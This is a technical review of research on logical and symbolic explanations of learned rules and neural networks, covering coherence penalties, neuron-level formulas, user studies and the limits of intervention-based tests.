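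At first, the learned rules were often very long. Glauer and colleagues added a penalty for length and another for conditions that only partly counted, but still found the rules "somewhat arbitrary". They then added two penalties based on an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they are related. The first applies when one feature in a rule implies another. For instance, all support with medicines is delivered through the body, so a rule that mentions medicines doesn't need to mention bodily delivery. The second applies when two features in a rule exclude each other, such as bupropion, a drug taken as a pill, and "not a pill".

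Each condition has a weight between 0 and 1, and the penalty for a redundant pair is the smaller of the two weights. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.4, and the learner can avoid it by reducing the lower weight to 0. These constraints are soft, so the learner may violate them if that improves accuracy enough. Pazzani and colleagues had used hard constraints in their work on dementia.

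The system predicted outcomes more accurately than decision trees and a linear model, and nearly as accurately as a deep neural network. Some of its rules make sense to a reader with the right knowledge. One lowers the predicted success of a programme if a doctor is involved and the researchers use biochemical tests to verify that people have stopped smoking. Verification should lower the recorded success rate, since some people say they have stopped when they haven't.

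However, the ontology penalties remove only redundancy and contradiction. They would not have removed the rule about bands and airlines, because having many bands neither implies nor excludes having new airlines. One published rule still has five conditions, three of them negative. They cover the participants' role, how the trial measured abstinence, whether the programme included action planning, how it was delivered, and the share of women.

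The weights also make the rules harder to read than they look. Another rule raises the prediction if the participants are adults (weight 1), a doctor is involved (0.46) and the treatment includes a pill (0.39). When a condition fails, the rule loses a share of its effect equal to that condition's weight. If no doctor is involved but the other conditions hold, the rule keeps 54% of its effect, though a reader who takes "and" literally would expect it to have none.

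Glauer and colleagues left an evaluation with users and experts for future work. Among other things, they wanted to find out whether experts prefer rules that combine different kinds of feature, such as treatment and population, or rules that stay within one kind. A score based on similarity assumes that people prefer the latter.

Experts can also rank predicates by relevance. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, used such rankings for deep relational machines, which are neural networks whose inputs are yes-or-no features defined in logic, such as whether a molecule contains a certain ring of atoms. To explain one prediction, their program looks for a rule that matches the network's predictions on that case and on similar ones. When several rules match equally well, as often happens, the program chooses the one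 whose predicates the expert ranked as most relevant.

In six of seven chemical and medical problems, the expert's ranking of predicates by relevance changed which explanation the program chose. In the seventh, the expert had given every predicate the same rank. Relevance only breaks ties, so using it never makes the chosen explanation agree less well with the network. But the program also can't choose a more coherent rule if it fits even slightly worse. Under the same policy, a learner would still choose a rule that pairs theatres with airlines over one that pairs theatres with concert halls.

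The expert was Ross King, who told Srinivasan and colleagues that hypotheses often "mix apples and oranges together" and that this seems to make little sense. King thought a hypothesis was more probable if its predicates were relevant and related to each other. He also suggested that a learner may mix predicates because its vocabulary has no simple expression for a concept, in which case the remedy is a better predicate.

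The program can also group conditions under invented predicates. Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem about which trains are heading east. Suppose a rule requires a short carriage, a closed carriage, a carriage with three wheels and a triangular load, and an expert considers the first two conditions more relevant than the others. The program prefers to group "short" with "closed" and "three wheels" with "triangular load", so that the conditions in each group are equally relevant. The grouping doesn't change the rule's predictions. But equal relevance is a weak reason for putting conditions together, since the number of wheels and the shape of the load may have nothing else in common.

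Srinivasan and colleagues point out that using an expert's preferences does not ensure that the expert will understand the result, and they did not test this. The dementia study gives more direct evidence about constraints, but its two neurologists only rated the rules and did not apply them to patients.

### Leaving out and grouping details

Researchers can also simplify an explanation after the rules are in place. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) studies two ways to do this using answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds sets of statements that satisfy the rules.

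In one of their examples, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or in mud. Suppose we want to explain the classification of three flowers. All three have spiky leaves, so that condition doesn't distinguish them and we can leave it out, which the researchers call removal. Growing in water and growing in mud both imply that a flower needs water, so we can replace each with "water or mud", which they call clustering.

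To state when this is safe, write $P$ for the program, $F$ for the facts about one case, $m$ for the simplification and $AS$ for the solver's results. For every case in the chosen set, it must be true that

$$m(AS(P \cup F)) = AS(m(P) \cup m(F)).$$

Simplifying the solver's conclusions gives the same result as simplifying the program and facts before running the solver. This is guaranteed only for the chosen cases. If a fourth flower grew in water and had a large head but smooth leaves, only the simplified program would imply that it has a scent.

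Saribatur and colleagues recruited people online and taught them invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each topic, participants saw two positive examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. Some saw full explanations, while others saw explanations with clustering, removal or both. The researchers report a final sample of 99, although their four groups add up to 97.

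| Explanation | People | Accuracy compared with full explanations | Answer time compared with full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | | |
| Clustering | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Removal | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Clustering and removal | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Faster (p = 0.018) |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort, but the evidence for removal is indirect. People who saw explanations with both changes were faster than those who saw clustering alone (p = 0.017), though removal alone made no significant difference. Only 15 people saw removal alone, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049).

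Clustering may have helped by giving people more information. Someone whose two example flowers both grew in water would learn from the full explanation that water counts. They would also learn about mud from the clustered explanation, and could use that information on new flowers. So the improvement in accuracy may not have come from a simpler or more coherent explanation.

The researchers also used all the cases, including those in the test, to work out which details were irrelevant, so nobody could lose marks because a removed detail turned out to matter. Outside an experiment, a removed detail might matter in a new case, as in the example of the flower with smooth leaves.

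Participants' confidence and their ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't differ significantly between groups, so the researchers would have found no benefit if they had relied on ratings alone. Across all groups, people classified 82% of positive cases correctly but only 70% of negative ones. People who checked temporal formulas showed a similar bias towards approval.

A stricter way to limit detail is to keep only a fixed number of features, even if this loses some accuracy. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for the few features that best determine a classifier's answers. They score a set of features by how often the classifier gives the same answer to two random cases that agree on those features. Suppose a bank gives loans to everyone with high income and low debt, and to no one else, and that half of applicants meet each condition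 independently. Two applicants with the same income level get the same answer 75% of the time. If age is unrelated to income and debt, two applicants of the same age get the same answer only 62.5% of the time. Income is therefore a better one-feature explanation than age.

Koriche and Bounia justify the limit on the grounds that people struggle to handle more than four or five interacting variables at once. Their experiments, on synthetic and real data, test how well their method finds the best features. Features that together determine an answer can be as unrelated as bands and airlines.

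### Putting rules into plain English

A sensible rule can be hard to read because of its labels. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) asked language models to reword rules that the program AMIE had found in Freebase, a large database of facts. One rule connects the labels `/time/event/instance_of_recurring_event` and `/sports/sports_championship/events`. It means that if an event is an instance of the World Series, it is one of the events of the World Series championship.

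The models did better when the prompt listed what type of thing each variable could stand for. With this information, the average correctness of GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations rose from 3.94 to 4.21 out of 5. The researchers then also asked the models to work through each rule in steps. Three people rated the explanations of 100 rules for correctness, meaning that they included every part of the rule in the right logical order, and for clarity:

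| Model | Correctness (of 5) | Clarity (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.67 | 4.70 |

Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues told the raters to judge an explanation's clarity regardless of whether the rule was sound, and had them rate soundness separately. In an earlier round, the raters found explanations of three-part rules less clear than those of two-part rules (4.12 against 4.30), but considered the three-part rules slightly more sound.

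A clear "if ... then" sentence can also hide how unreliable a rule is, because it doesn't show how often the rule is wrong. By default, AMIE keeps a rule even if the database confirms its conclusion in only 10% of the cases that meet its conditions. The researchers chose rules with high coverage, which is the share of known facts that a rule accounts for, but such rules can still make many wrong predictions. In rare cases, Gemini added a note that a rule was probably flawed.

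The raters judged the wording and did not have to use the rules on new cases. We can therefore tell from their scores that language models can remove the obstacle of strange labels, but not whether people would then apply the rules correctly.

### Teaching people to find faults

In the 2025 trial, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether machine-written explanations improved people's performance. They taught people to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. To test a circuit, you supply power at some point along it and see whether the bulb lights up. A good first test divides the possible faults as evenly as possible. If the smaller group contains a share $p$ of the possible faults, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

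$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With eight gates, a test that divides them into four and four gives 1 bit, while one that divides them into one and seven gives 0.54. The researchers scored participants' choices by this measure, scaled so that the best available test always earned 1.

The ILP system Hopper first learned the strategy as a series of five programs, each using the previous ones. The first program checks whether all the power from one gate passes through another. Later programs divide the gates into two groups, count them, find the most even division, and choose the test that produces it. Two language models for code, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder V2 15B, then described the programs in English. DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned these descriptions into an explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini scored the explanations, and the researchers chose from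 the top quarter.

The model judges scored these explanations higher than the hand-written templates from the earlier studies of games and sorting. They rated the templates as short on context and depth. Yet explanations based on such templates had helped people find two-move wins in the Island Game.

The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed results from 144. During training, 40 people got feedback on their answers but no explanations, 62 also saw the machine-written explanations, and 42 saw short explanations written by experts instead. The 15 test items covered three kinds of problem that can be solved with the same strategy: five were about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list.

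In the researchers' planned comparisons, the groups' scores did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The machine-written explanations therefore had no detectable explanatory effect, and neither did the experts' explanations across all participants.

The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first item. Among them, people with expert explanations did better on circuits than those without explanations (p = 0.046) and those with machine-written ones (p = 0.038). People with machine-written explanations again did no better than those without explanations (p = 0.75).

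This result is suggestive, but the subgroup had fewer than 20 people per condition on average, and the researchers chose it after finding nothing in the planned comparisons. They also divided people by reading time. On the list problems, experts' explanations then seemed to help strong starters who read slowly, but on the harder water problems they seemed to help strong starters who read quickly. If concise explanations help in general, it is odd that the benefit appeared in different subgroups for different problems.

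Length may be one reason the machine-written explanations did no better. The expert explanation of how to choose a test has 38 words. It tells the reader to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written version has about 320 words and gives names such as "Circuit Divider" and "Optimal Test Finder" to steps in the same simple procedure. The researchers had asked the models to be concise, but the judges' criteria also included depth, creativity and level of detail. Given the cognitive window from the earlier experiments, we would expect little benefit from an explanation that takes more effort than the problem itself.

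Mistakes may be another reason. Suppose gate 1 feeds the test point, the test point feeds gate 2, and gate 3 feeds the same bulb through a separate branch. The bulb needs power from both branches. If it lights when we power the test point, gates 2 and 3 must both be working, so the fault is in gate 1. The experts' explanation divides the gates correctly. According to the machine-written explanation, only gates powered solely by the test point are certainly working, which wrongly leaves gate 3 under suspicion. The researchers chose the machine-written explanation because they thought it described the learned strategy correctly, and rejected higher-scoring ones for ignoring the circuit's structure.

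The model judges missed mistakes too. DeepSeek R1, working without the descriptions from the coding models, wrote an explanation that counted the gates before and after each test point along a single path. That method is wrong for circuits with branches. DeepSeek R1 still gave the explanation 8 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 6 and o3-mini gave it 9.

Much stronger language models are available now and would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence of how well current models could explain the strategy. It gives a better reason to distrust evaluation by model judges, because their high scores did not predict that people would learn more. In *Rule2Text*, too, the correlation between model judges' and people's ratings of correctness was only 0.22 to 0.53.

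### Coherent formulas and coherent stories

The work on coherence scores supports the view that logic itself does not make rules incoherent. Mahya and Fürnkranz obtained more closely related conditions from the same kinds of rules and the same data, at about the same accuracy. The language could already express those rules, and a different way of choosing was enough to find them. As King pointed out, though, if a vocabulary lacks a needed predicate, as when a learner has to describe parity without "exclusive or", every available formula may be awkward.

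The knowledge of what belongs together came from WordNet, an ontology or an expert, though, rather than from logic, just as chess experts supplied the structure in Shapiro's work. Researchers can change which rules learners choose, but hardly anyone has tested the more coherent rules on readers, so we don't know how much they help.

Rewording can't show that a formula was coherent, because a fluent account may add connections that the formula doesn't contain. An example is the rule that predicts a high quality of living for cities with many bands and few new airlines. A language model could explain that bands are a sign of a rich cultural life and that few new airlines are a sign of a mature, stable economy. These connections sound reasonable, but the learner found only that the two conditions separated the examples well.

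The model could defend the opposite rule just as easily, by saying that several new airlines are a sign of a growing, well-connected city. So the argument from generality applies to prose as well as to logic. If a model can write a convincing account of any rule, its account of one rule is no evidence that the rule is coherent.

Experimenters could detect changes to the rule itself by asking people to classify new cases using only the reworded version, then comparing their answers with the formula's. This would reveal the mistake about gate 3 but not an invented reason, because adding "since the economy is mature" to the rule about airlines changes none of its predictions. To test for invented reasons, they could give a model both the learned rule and its opposite, without saying which one the data supported, and ask it to explain each. If readers found both explanations equally convincing,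 the one about the mature economy would give them no reason to believe the rule.

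## What a formula fitted to a neural network shows

A rule that a learner returns makes its own predictions. When a formula is offered as an explanation of a neural network, the network makes the predictions, and the formula is a claim about the network that may be false. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the network behaves. A faithful explanation can still be incoherent, because the network itself may respond to unrelated things.

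### Reading a formula off a network

In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) require every input to their networks to be a concept with a name that people understand, scored from 0 to 1. For a photograph of a bird, one network turns the pixels into scores for features of parts such as the beak and wings. A second network, the logic explained network, uses those scores to identify the species. The second network can make the decision itself or imitate an opaque network that researchers want to explain.

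Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, describe a version that produces a formula for each class as follows:

1. For each concept $j$, add up the sizes of the weights that connect it to the rest of the network. Call the total $\gamma_j$.
2. Convert the totals into importances between 0 and 1, using $\tilde{\alpha}_j = e^{(\gamma_j - \gamma_{\max})/\tau}$. The setting $\tau$ controls how far the less important concepts fall behind.
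3. Multiply each concept's score by its importance before the network uses it. During training, penalise the network for spreading importance over many concepts.
4. After training, keep only the concepts with an importance of at least 0.5, and round their scores to yes or no.
5. Run many examples through the network, and record in a table which of these concepts each example had and whether the network put it in the class.
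6. Turn each row where the network said yes into a conjunction. Join the conjunctions with "or", starting with those that cover the most examples, for as long as this improves accuracy on separate data.

If three concepts have totals of 3, 2.5 and 0.5 and $\tau$ is 1, their importances are 1, 0.61 and 0.08, so the formula can mention only the first two.

The last two steps are essentially the method that gives any consistent set of labels a formula, so it is no surprise that a formula comes out. A better sign is that the formula is short and agrees with the network on new examples. In one test, the network had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the formula was

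$$\text{odd} \leftrightarrow \text{one} \oplus \text{three} \oplus \text{five} \oplus \text{seven} \oplus \text{nine},$$

where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or". Each picture shows one digit, so the formula simply lists the odd digits. It is correct, but it makes sense as a description of oddness only to readers who already know what odd numbers are. It also leaves out how the first network recognises a seven.

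Barbiero and colleagues trained networks on five different splits of each data set and tested the formulas on examples held back from training:

| Task | Agreement between formula and network | Consistency of the concepts in the formulas across splits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient survives intensive care | 79.1% | 28.8% |
| Whether a country is an electoral democracy | 90.9% | 46.3% |
| Whether a digit is odd or even | 99.6% | 100% |
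| Which of 200 species a bird belongs to | 99.9% | 35.5% |

The intensive care result shows that the explanation from a self-explaining network of this kind does not always match the network's predictions perfectly, although Ciravegna and colleagues write that it will. Rounding is one likely reason. Scores of 0.1 and 0.7 for two concepts become "no" and "yes", and so do scores of 0.2 and 0.9, but the network's predictions for the two cases may differ.

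The figure for birds should also be compared with a baseline. If the network chooses each species about equally often, a formula that is never true will agree with it about any one species 99.5% of the time. The low consistency is harder to interpret, because different formulas may fit the same network about equally well, or networks trained on slightly different data may really rely on different concepts.

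### Formulas for single neurons

The inputs to most networks are pixels or words, and nobody has named what the neurons inside respond to. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for a formula for each neuron. They studied 512 neurons in a network that recognises scenes, using images in which people had labelled every region with concepts such as "water", "blue" or "bathtub". They counted a neuron as active wherever its activation was in its top 0.5%, and scored each formula by its overlap with the neuron:

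$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true}}{\text{pixels where at least one of these holds}}.$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a neuron is active on 100 pixels and a formula is true of 150, with 50 in common, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten that score best. It extends each with another concept, using "and", "or" and "not", keeps the ten best again, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

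For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A formula of length ten scored 0.17. It listed baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports venues, but excluded football fields.

Another neuron's formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape", three seemingly unrelated things. After looking at the images, Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails. The labels didn't include vertical rails, so the search could describe the neuron only by listing things that have them.

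Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 had learned something meaningful. The other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the words in the formula were not obviously related, so someone who judged only the words would have dismissed nearly a third of the meaningful neurons as incoherent.

But the researchers themselves decided what counted as meaningful, and a person who looks at enough pictures of cradles, buses and fire escapes will probably find something the pictures have in common. A stricter test would be to show the network pictures of other things with rails, such as prison windows, and see whether the neuron responds.

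### What the overlap score shows

The search always returns some best formula, even for a neuron that responds to nothing in particular. Allowing longer formulas also can't lower the best possible score. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) say in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that with no limit on length, the best score would converge to 1. This requires labels detailed enough to separate the pixels where the neuron is active from those where it isn't, but is otherwise the same as the argument from generality.

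In Mu and Andreas's study, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Both scores are low. If a neuron and a formula covered the same number of pixels, a score of 0.099 would mean that the formula covered only 18% of the neuron's pixels. To know how much the increase matters, we would need scores from the same search on a network with random weights, or on activations shuffled among the images.

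The choice of score also affects which explanation looks best. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks the measures researchers use, and gives the example of a neuron that is active only for pets. Suppose the test images show three pets, two wild animals and a car. Recall, the share of the neuron's activity that an explanation covers, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". The overlap score is 1 for "pet" but 3/5 for "animal", so it favours the correct explanation, "pet".

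Even a perfect overlap would describe only part of a neuron's behaviour. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out that the original method covers only the highest activations, so they group a neuron's activations into ranges and look for a formula for each.

La Rosa and Gilpin also checked whether the usual search finds the best formula, which it can miss because it keeps only a few candidates at each step. They devised a method guaranteed to find the best formula up to a given length, and compared the two on three image networks. The usual search missed the best formula for 9%, 23% and 39% of neurons, respectively. But the better formulas scored only slightly higher, averaging 0.077 against 0.073 in the first network. As with Shapiro's chess trees, quite different formulas can fit almost equally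 well.

For one neuron, the two methods returned formulas with the same score:

- (ball pit or flower) and not dining room
- (flower and not dining room) or ball pit

The two formulas differ only on a ball pit in a dining room. The first implies that the neuron would not respond to one and the second implies that it would, but no image in the data shows one. La Rosa and Gilpin call that part of the first formula "unverified". No score calculated from these images could show which formula is right, so somebody would have to make a picture of a ball pit in a dining room.

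### Changing the picture

Mu and Andreas did make new pictures for some of their formulas. One neuron that contributes strongly to the answer "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron responds to water that isn't blue and contributes to the answer "swimming hole". When they turned the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto".

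The second change fooled several other networks trained on the same images, which suggests a bias in the images. The igloo fooled only the network under study.

Mu and Andreas found similar weaknesses in a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and makes the answer "contradiction" more likely. In one example, the first sentence is about three women preparing a meal, and the second says that the ladies are cooking. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered that the two contradict each other.

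*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, criticizes Mu and Andreas for not validating whether their explanations are grounded in the model. This seems too harsh, because the altered examples changed the network's answers when they might not have. That result is much better evidence than an overlap score of 0.1.

But these are a few chosen examples, and some worked more reliably than others. Pasting in an igloo also affects many neurons, so it doesn't prove that this neuron was responsible. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

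### Which connectives the network may use

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) builds the logic into the network instead of fitting a formula afterwards. The model first scores named concepts, as a logic explained network does, then combines them in pairs and learns a connective for each pair. There are 16 possible connectives, because two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations of values and a connective can give either answer for each. To make training possible, the model uses versions of the connectives that work on scores between 0 and 1. For example, "exclusive or" becomes $a + b - 2ab$. Finally, the model adds up the results, using different weights for each class.

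Vemuri and colleagues tested the model on data they had generated from known rules, which is a stronger test than most explanations face. When the rule was that exactly one of two concepts is present, an earlier system called DCR, which has only "and", "or" and "not", returned

$$(c_1 \land \neg c_2) \lor (\neg c_1 \land c_2),$$

while their model returned $c_1 \oplus c_2$. With three concepts joined by "exclusive or", the new model's formula mentions each concept once, but DCR's has to list four combinations of all three. As with parity, the length of the explanation depended on the connectives available. The new model also recovered three rules about which shapes appear in an image, with no errors.

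Fewer connectives can also make the model less accurate. Vemuri and colleagues removed "exclusive or", "implies" and six others, leaving "and", "or", "not" and some trivial ones:

| Connectives | Bird species | Animals | General images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| 8 | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |

The extra connectives clearly helped the model, but they aren't necessarily easy for people. People in Feldman's experiments found concepts based on "exclusive or" hard to learn.

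Vemuri and colleagues also found that the model did just as well when a computer paired the concepts at random as when the model learned which to pair, so they used random pairs. One of their rules for birds says that a grasshopper sparrow has either a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both. If the computer paired these two features at random, their appearing together is no evidence that they have a special connection in this species, though a reader might conclude that they do. The model learned only which connective to use and how much weight to give the result.

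They also tested the model by correcting the most misleading combination of concepts in misclassified images and measuring how much the model's confidence in the right answer increased. The average increase was 0.52, compared with at most 0.36 for the other concept-based models. This shows that the combinations influence the model's decisions, which a good fit alone can't show.

### When almost any algorithm matches a network

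Interventions are the standard way to test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that passing such a test can be very weak evidence that the network uses it.

One task is to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. A simple algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name.

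To test whether a language model works this way, researchers need a map that translates the model's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent the variable. They run the model on the sentence about Kristi, replace those coordinates with their values from a sentence in which the person named first is the giver, and translate the result back into activations. If the model uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm.

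Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the definition of a match doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network under these conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
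- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to represent the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can encode what the algorithm would do on each input and produce activations that make the network do the same.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments with a sufficiently complex map, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm almost perfectly even to untrained language models with random weights. In another task, however, they couldn't match an algorithm that starts by copying its first input, perhaps because their maps were still too simple.

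This result resembles the argument from generality because both involve so much freedom that a match would exist anyway. The remedies are similar too. With linear maps, the score more closely followed the model's progress in learning the task, so a match was more informative. The complex maps also failed on names that had not appeared in training. But Sutter and colleagues can't say in general how complex a map should be, and they recommend linear maps only when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly.

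A formula that merely lists its examples is long, so a reader can see that something is wrong. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm is short and coherent, but all the complexity is in the map, which a reader of the algorithm never sees, so limiting the length of the explanation wouldn't help. The algorithm is more like the rule `positive(A) :- special(A)`, which is short only because somebody has put the whole answer into the definition of `special`.

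Mu and Andreas avoid this problem because they describe single neurons directly, without a map, and use labels that people chose in advance. But this means they can't detect a concept spread over many neurons.

### Faithful reports of incoherent networks

The formula for the neuron that responds to both clean rooms and igloos is incoherent but useful. If the search had penalised unrelated concepts, it might have left out the igloos, and nobody would have known to paste an igloo into an image of a corridor. A penalty for incoherence makes sense when people want a sensible rule about the world, but it can hide the faults they are looking for when they want to know what a network does.

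Ciravegna and colleagues make a similar point with the formula "snow and tree ↔ wolf". The formula is absurd as a description of wolves, but if it described a network, it would show that the training pictures of wolves were taken in snowy woods.

A formula that is easy to understand can also indicate a flaw in the network. In the network that compares sentences, Mu and Andreas found that the better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (r = −0.60). The neurons with the clearest formulas had learned shortcuts, such as reacting to "nobody". In the network for scenes, the correlation was positive (r = 0.31).

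So an incoherent formula doesn't prove that the explanation has failed. The network itself may be incoherent, as with the igloos. The vocabulary may lack a word for what the neuron detects, as with the vertical rails. Or the search may have picked one of several formulas that fit equally well. New inputs can help tell these cases apart. If the neuron responds to rails on things the formula doesn't mention, the vocabulary was the problem.

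None of this shows that people can use the formulas. Barbiero and colleagues assume that laypeople can handle about nine terms, a limit they take from research on memory. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) explains a network's decisions about measurements over time with formulas in signal temporal logic, and limits the formulas' size to keep them interpretable. But people did badly at checking what even short formulas of this kind permit.

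Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that used rules, logic or other symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. They found that few studies involved people and that researchers evaluated their methods in very different ways. Researchers could run an experiment with altered pictures like Mu and Andreas's, giving people a neuron's formula and asking which of several pictures will change the network's answer. People who understood a faithful formula should do better than people who had seen only examples of the network's answers, even if the formula combined seemingly unrelated things, such as clean rooms and igloos.
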